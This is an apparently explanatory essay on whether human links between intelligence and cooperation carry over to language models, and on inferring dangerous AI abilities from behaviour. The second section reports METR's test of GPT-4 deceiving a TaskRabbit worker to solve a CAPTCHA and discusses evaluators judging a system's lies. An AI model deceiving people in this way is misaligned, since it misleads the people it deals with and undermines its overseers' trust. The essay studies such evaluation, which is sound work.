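The human result comes from Proto, Rustichini and Sofianos (2019), in *Intelligence, Personality, and Gains from Cooperation in Repeated Interactions*. They formed groups that differed in intelligence but were otherwise very similar, and had them play games such as the prisoner's dilemma. In this game, each of two players does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. In the 2014 version, *Higher Intelligence Groups Have Higher Cooperation Rates in the Repeated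 Prisoner's Dilemma*, cooperation began at similar rates in all the groups, then rose to almost 100% in the more intelligent groups and fell in the others.

*Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (Li and Shirado, 2025) compared four pairs of models from 2024 and early 2025. Each pair had an ordinary model and a version of it, or a close relative, that reasons at length before answering. Each model played each game 100 times, and most games lasted a single round. In the public goods game, four players decide whether to put their points into a common pot, which is doubled and shared equally. A player who puts in 100 points gets back 50, and the other three gain 50 each.

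| Developer | Prisoner's dilemma, ordinary → reasoning | Public goods game, ordinary → reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 95% → 16% | 96% → 20% |
| Google | 96% → 3% | 100% → 2% |
| DeepSeek | 3% → 0% | 23% → 0% |
| Anthropic | 100% → 96% | 99% → 93% |

The two studies compare different kinds of groups. Proto and his co-authors compared people who differ in intelligence, a fairly stable trait. Li and Shirado compared models that do or don't reason at length, which is more like comparing people who answer at once with people who stop to think. Li and Shirado draw this parallel themselves, citing a study by Rand and co-authors in which people who decided faster cooperated more, although researchers still argue about how to interpret it. If that study is right, the models resemble people in this respect.

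The games don't match either, and this matters because repeating a game can change which strategy earns more. Suppose each player gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 5 and the other player gets nothing. In a single round, defecting always earns more. Now suppose the game continues after each round with probability q, and the partner cooperates until the first defection and never again. Cooperating throughout earns 3 / (1 − q) points on average, and defecting throughout earns 5 + q / (1 − q). With q = 0.75, that is 12 points for cooperating and 8 for defecting. Cooperating throughout earns at least as many points as defecting throughout whenever q is at least 0.5.

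A selfish player who calculates well will therefore defect in the single round and cooperate in the repeated game. Better reasoning about one's own gains could produce both the human result and the drop in the models' cooperation. Proto and colleagues found that intelligence mattered most when a short-run gain led to a long-run loss, which fits this explanation.

Li and Shirado also ran a ten-round public goods game, which is closer to the human experiment. Groups of four GPT-4o models kept cooperating almost all the time, while groups of four o1 models cooperated only about 20% of the time. The GPT-4o groups earned 3,932 points on average and the o1 groups 740. These totals are consistent with the group gaining 100 points for each of 40 possible contributions, so the earnings mostly reflect the cooperation rates.

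Even here, the researchers didn't tell the models that the game would repeat. They wrote only that future interactions were uncertain, partly to keep the models from relying on training data about repeated games. A player who doesn't expect another round has little selfish reason to cooperate. Cooperation is also harder to maintain among four players than between two, because a player can't punish one defector without also hurting the other two.

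The two experiments are probably most comparable in the opening round. People in the more and less intelligent groups started out about equally cooperative, while GPT-4o started at 95% cooperation and o1 at 20%. The results do differ, but only in that intelligence was unrelated to cooperation in people and negatively related to it in the models. The interesting part of the human result came later, as the players learned from one another.

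Even among people, the relation between intelligence and cooperation depends on the circumstances. In *Intelligence Disclosure and Cooperation in Repeated Interactions*, Lambrecht, Proto and colleagues told players how intelligent their partners were. This reduced cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma, because more intelligent players had less trust in less intelligent partners. If one piece of information can weaken the correlation in people, the correlation may well change when the players are machines.

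Comparing models within a family holds the developer fixed, and the link between reasoning and cooperation varies widely from one developer to another. OpenAI's and Google's reasoning models cooperated far less than their ordinary models, while Anthropic's two models differed little. DeepSeek's ordinary model hardly cooperated in the prisoner's dilemma, so there was little room for a drop. Averaging the drops in that game for OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek would have predicted a drop of 58 points for Anthropic, but the actual drop was 4.

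Li and Shirado also varied the amount of reasoning directly. GPT-4o cooperated 96% of the time when it answered at once and 33% of the time when it worked through 15 steps. This is the best evidence that the reasoning caused the drop, but the content of the steps may have mattered as well as their number. GPT-4o wrote the steps itself, and in the one example they describe, the last step was to consider uncertainty and "ensure self-interest". An experimenter could separate the effect of content from the effect of length by testing equally long reasoning that considers what is best for the group.

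The measures of cooperation aren't fully interchangeable either. Across the eight models, cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma correlates at 0.99 with cooperation in the public goods game, but at only about 0.35 with generosity in the dictator game, where a player decides how much to give away. DeepSeek's ordinary model gave away nearly half of its points but defected in 97 of 100 prisoner's dilemmas. These figures are only a rough guide because they come from eight models by four developers.

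The human correlation therefore hasn't been shown to reverse in models. Several reasoning models from that period were much less cooperative in games that seemed to have no later rounds, which matters to anyone who has such models work together. Testing for a reversal would require many newer models from different developers, with their ability measured on separate tests. The models would need to play the repeated prisoner's dilemma in matched groups and know the chance of another round, as people in such experiments usually do.

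### Inferring dangerous abilities from behaviour

Safety evaluators often have to infer one ability from another. METR, for example, tested whether GPT-4 could get a worker on TaskRabbit, an odd-jobs site, to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep out bots. The evaluators wanted to know whether the model could deceive people and pursue plans on its own. Rushing observes that evaluators use such tests to look for the underlying competencies "often found in humans and more intelligent animals". The inference depends on a causal model of how a mind produces behaviour, and most of our causal models are based on people.

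Critics reply that people see minds everywhere, even in simple chatbots. Rushing reconstructs their advice as the rule that behaviour gives no evidence of a mental ability unless we have a theoretical reason to expect that ability in the system. For understanding language, that reason might be that the system connects words to things in the world, which philosophers call symbol grounding.

Rushing thinks the rule leads to an absurd result. Let H mean that the system has the ability, E that it passes the test, and A that it has the theoretical feature. The critics hold that passing is no evidence by itself, so Pr(H | E) = Pr(H). They also hold that passing counts in favour of H when the feature is present, that failing counts against H when it is absent, and that the feature makes a pass more convincing. Rushing proves that anyone who accepts all of this must also accept

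Pr(A | not E) > Pr(A | E).

In words, a system that fails the test is more likely to have the feature than one that passes.

To see why, suppose that among systems that pass, the chance of having the ability is 80% with the feature and 30% without it, and that among systems that fail, it is 60% and 10%. If passing by itself is no evidence of the ability, the overall chance must be the same in both groups, say 40%. Then 20% of the systems that pass must have the feature, compared with 60% of those that fail. Failing would therefore be evidence that a system has the feature, which is implausible if, for example, the test is answering questions and the feature is understanding words.

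A more moderate critic could allow that behaviour is very weak evidence of an ability. Suppose passing a test raises the probability of the ability by a small amount ε. The gap in that probability between systems that pass and systems that fail is then ε divided by the probability of failing. With ε = 0.01 and a 90% chance of failing, the gap is about 0.01, so the original problem nearly always returns. The gap is large only if failing is rare, and Rushing objects that sophisticated behaviour would then be commonplace.

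That last objection is weaker than the rest of his argument because it depends on the population. Few objects in the world can answer questions in fluent sentences, but nearly every current language model can. A critic can therefore reasonably hold that fluent answers are weak evidence of which language models understand what they write.

The same test result can also deserve different weight in a person and a machine. Suppose 90% of the people and language models that have an ability pass a test for it. If only 3% of people without the ability pass, a pass raises the probability that a person has it from 20% to 88%. If 60% of language models without it pass, because their training data contained many similar answers, a pass raises the probability for a model from 20% to only 27%. *A Bayesian epistemology for LLM evaluation* gives a general account of this, in which how much we already know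 about a kind of system determines how much weight to give its behaviour relative to evidence about its inner workings.

Evaluators can accept all this and still defend their practice. Their best defence is Rushing's recommendation to consider several causal models at once, weigh each by its plausibility, and change the weights when a system surprises them. An evaluator who catches a system in a lie might assign a 30% probability to deliberate deception and 70% to copying a familiar story. If the probability that the system is able to deceive is 90% under the first explanation and 10% under the second, the overall probability is 34%. Further lies in situations unlike any familiar story would make deliberate deception more plausible. If its weight rose to 80%, the overall probability would be 74%.

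This is a good reason to take alarming behaviour seriously before anyone fully understands its cause, but a weaker reason to be reassured by human correlations. Go programs that play better than any human have lost to the simple strategy of surrounding their stones, which a person who can beat a Go champion would surely notice. An evaluator who relied on the human pattern would have seen no need to test for this weakness.
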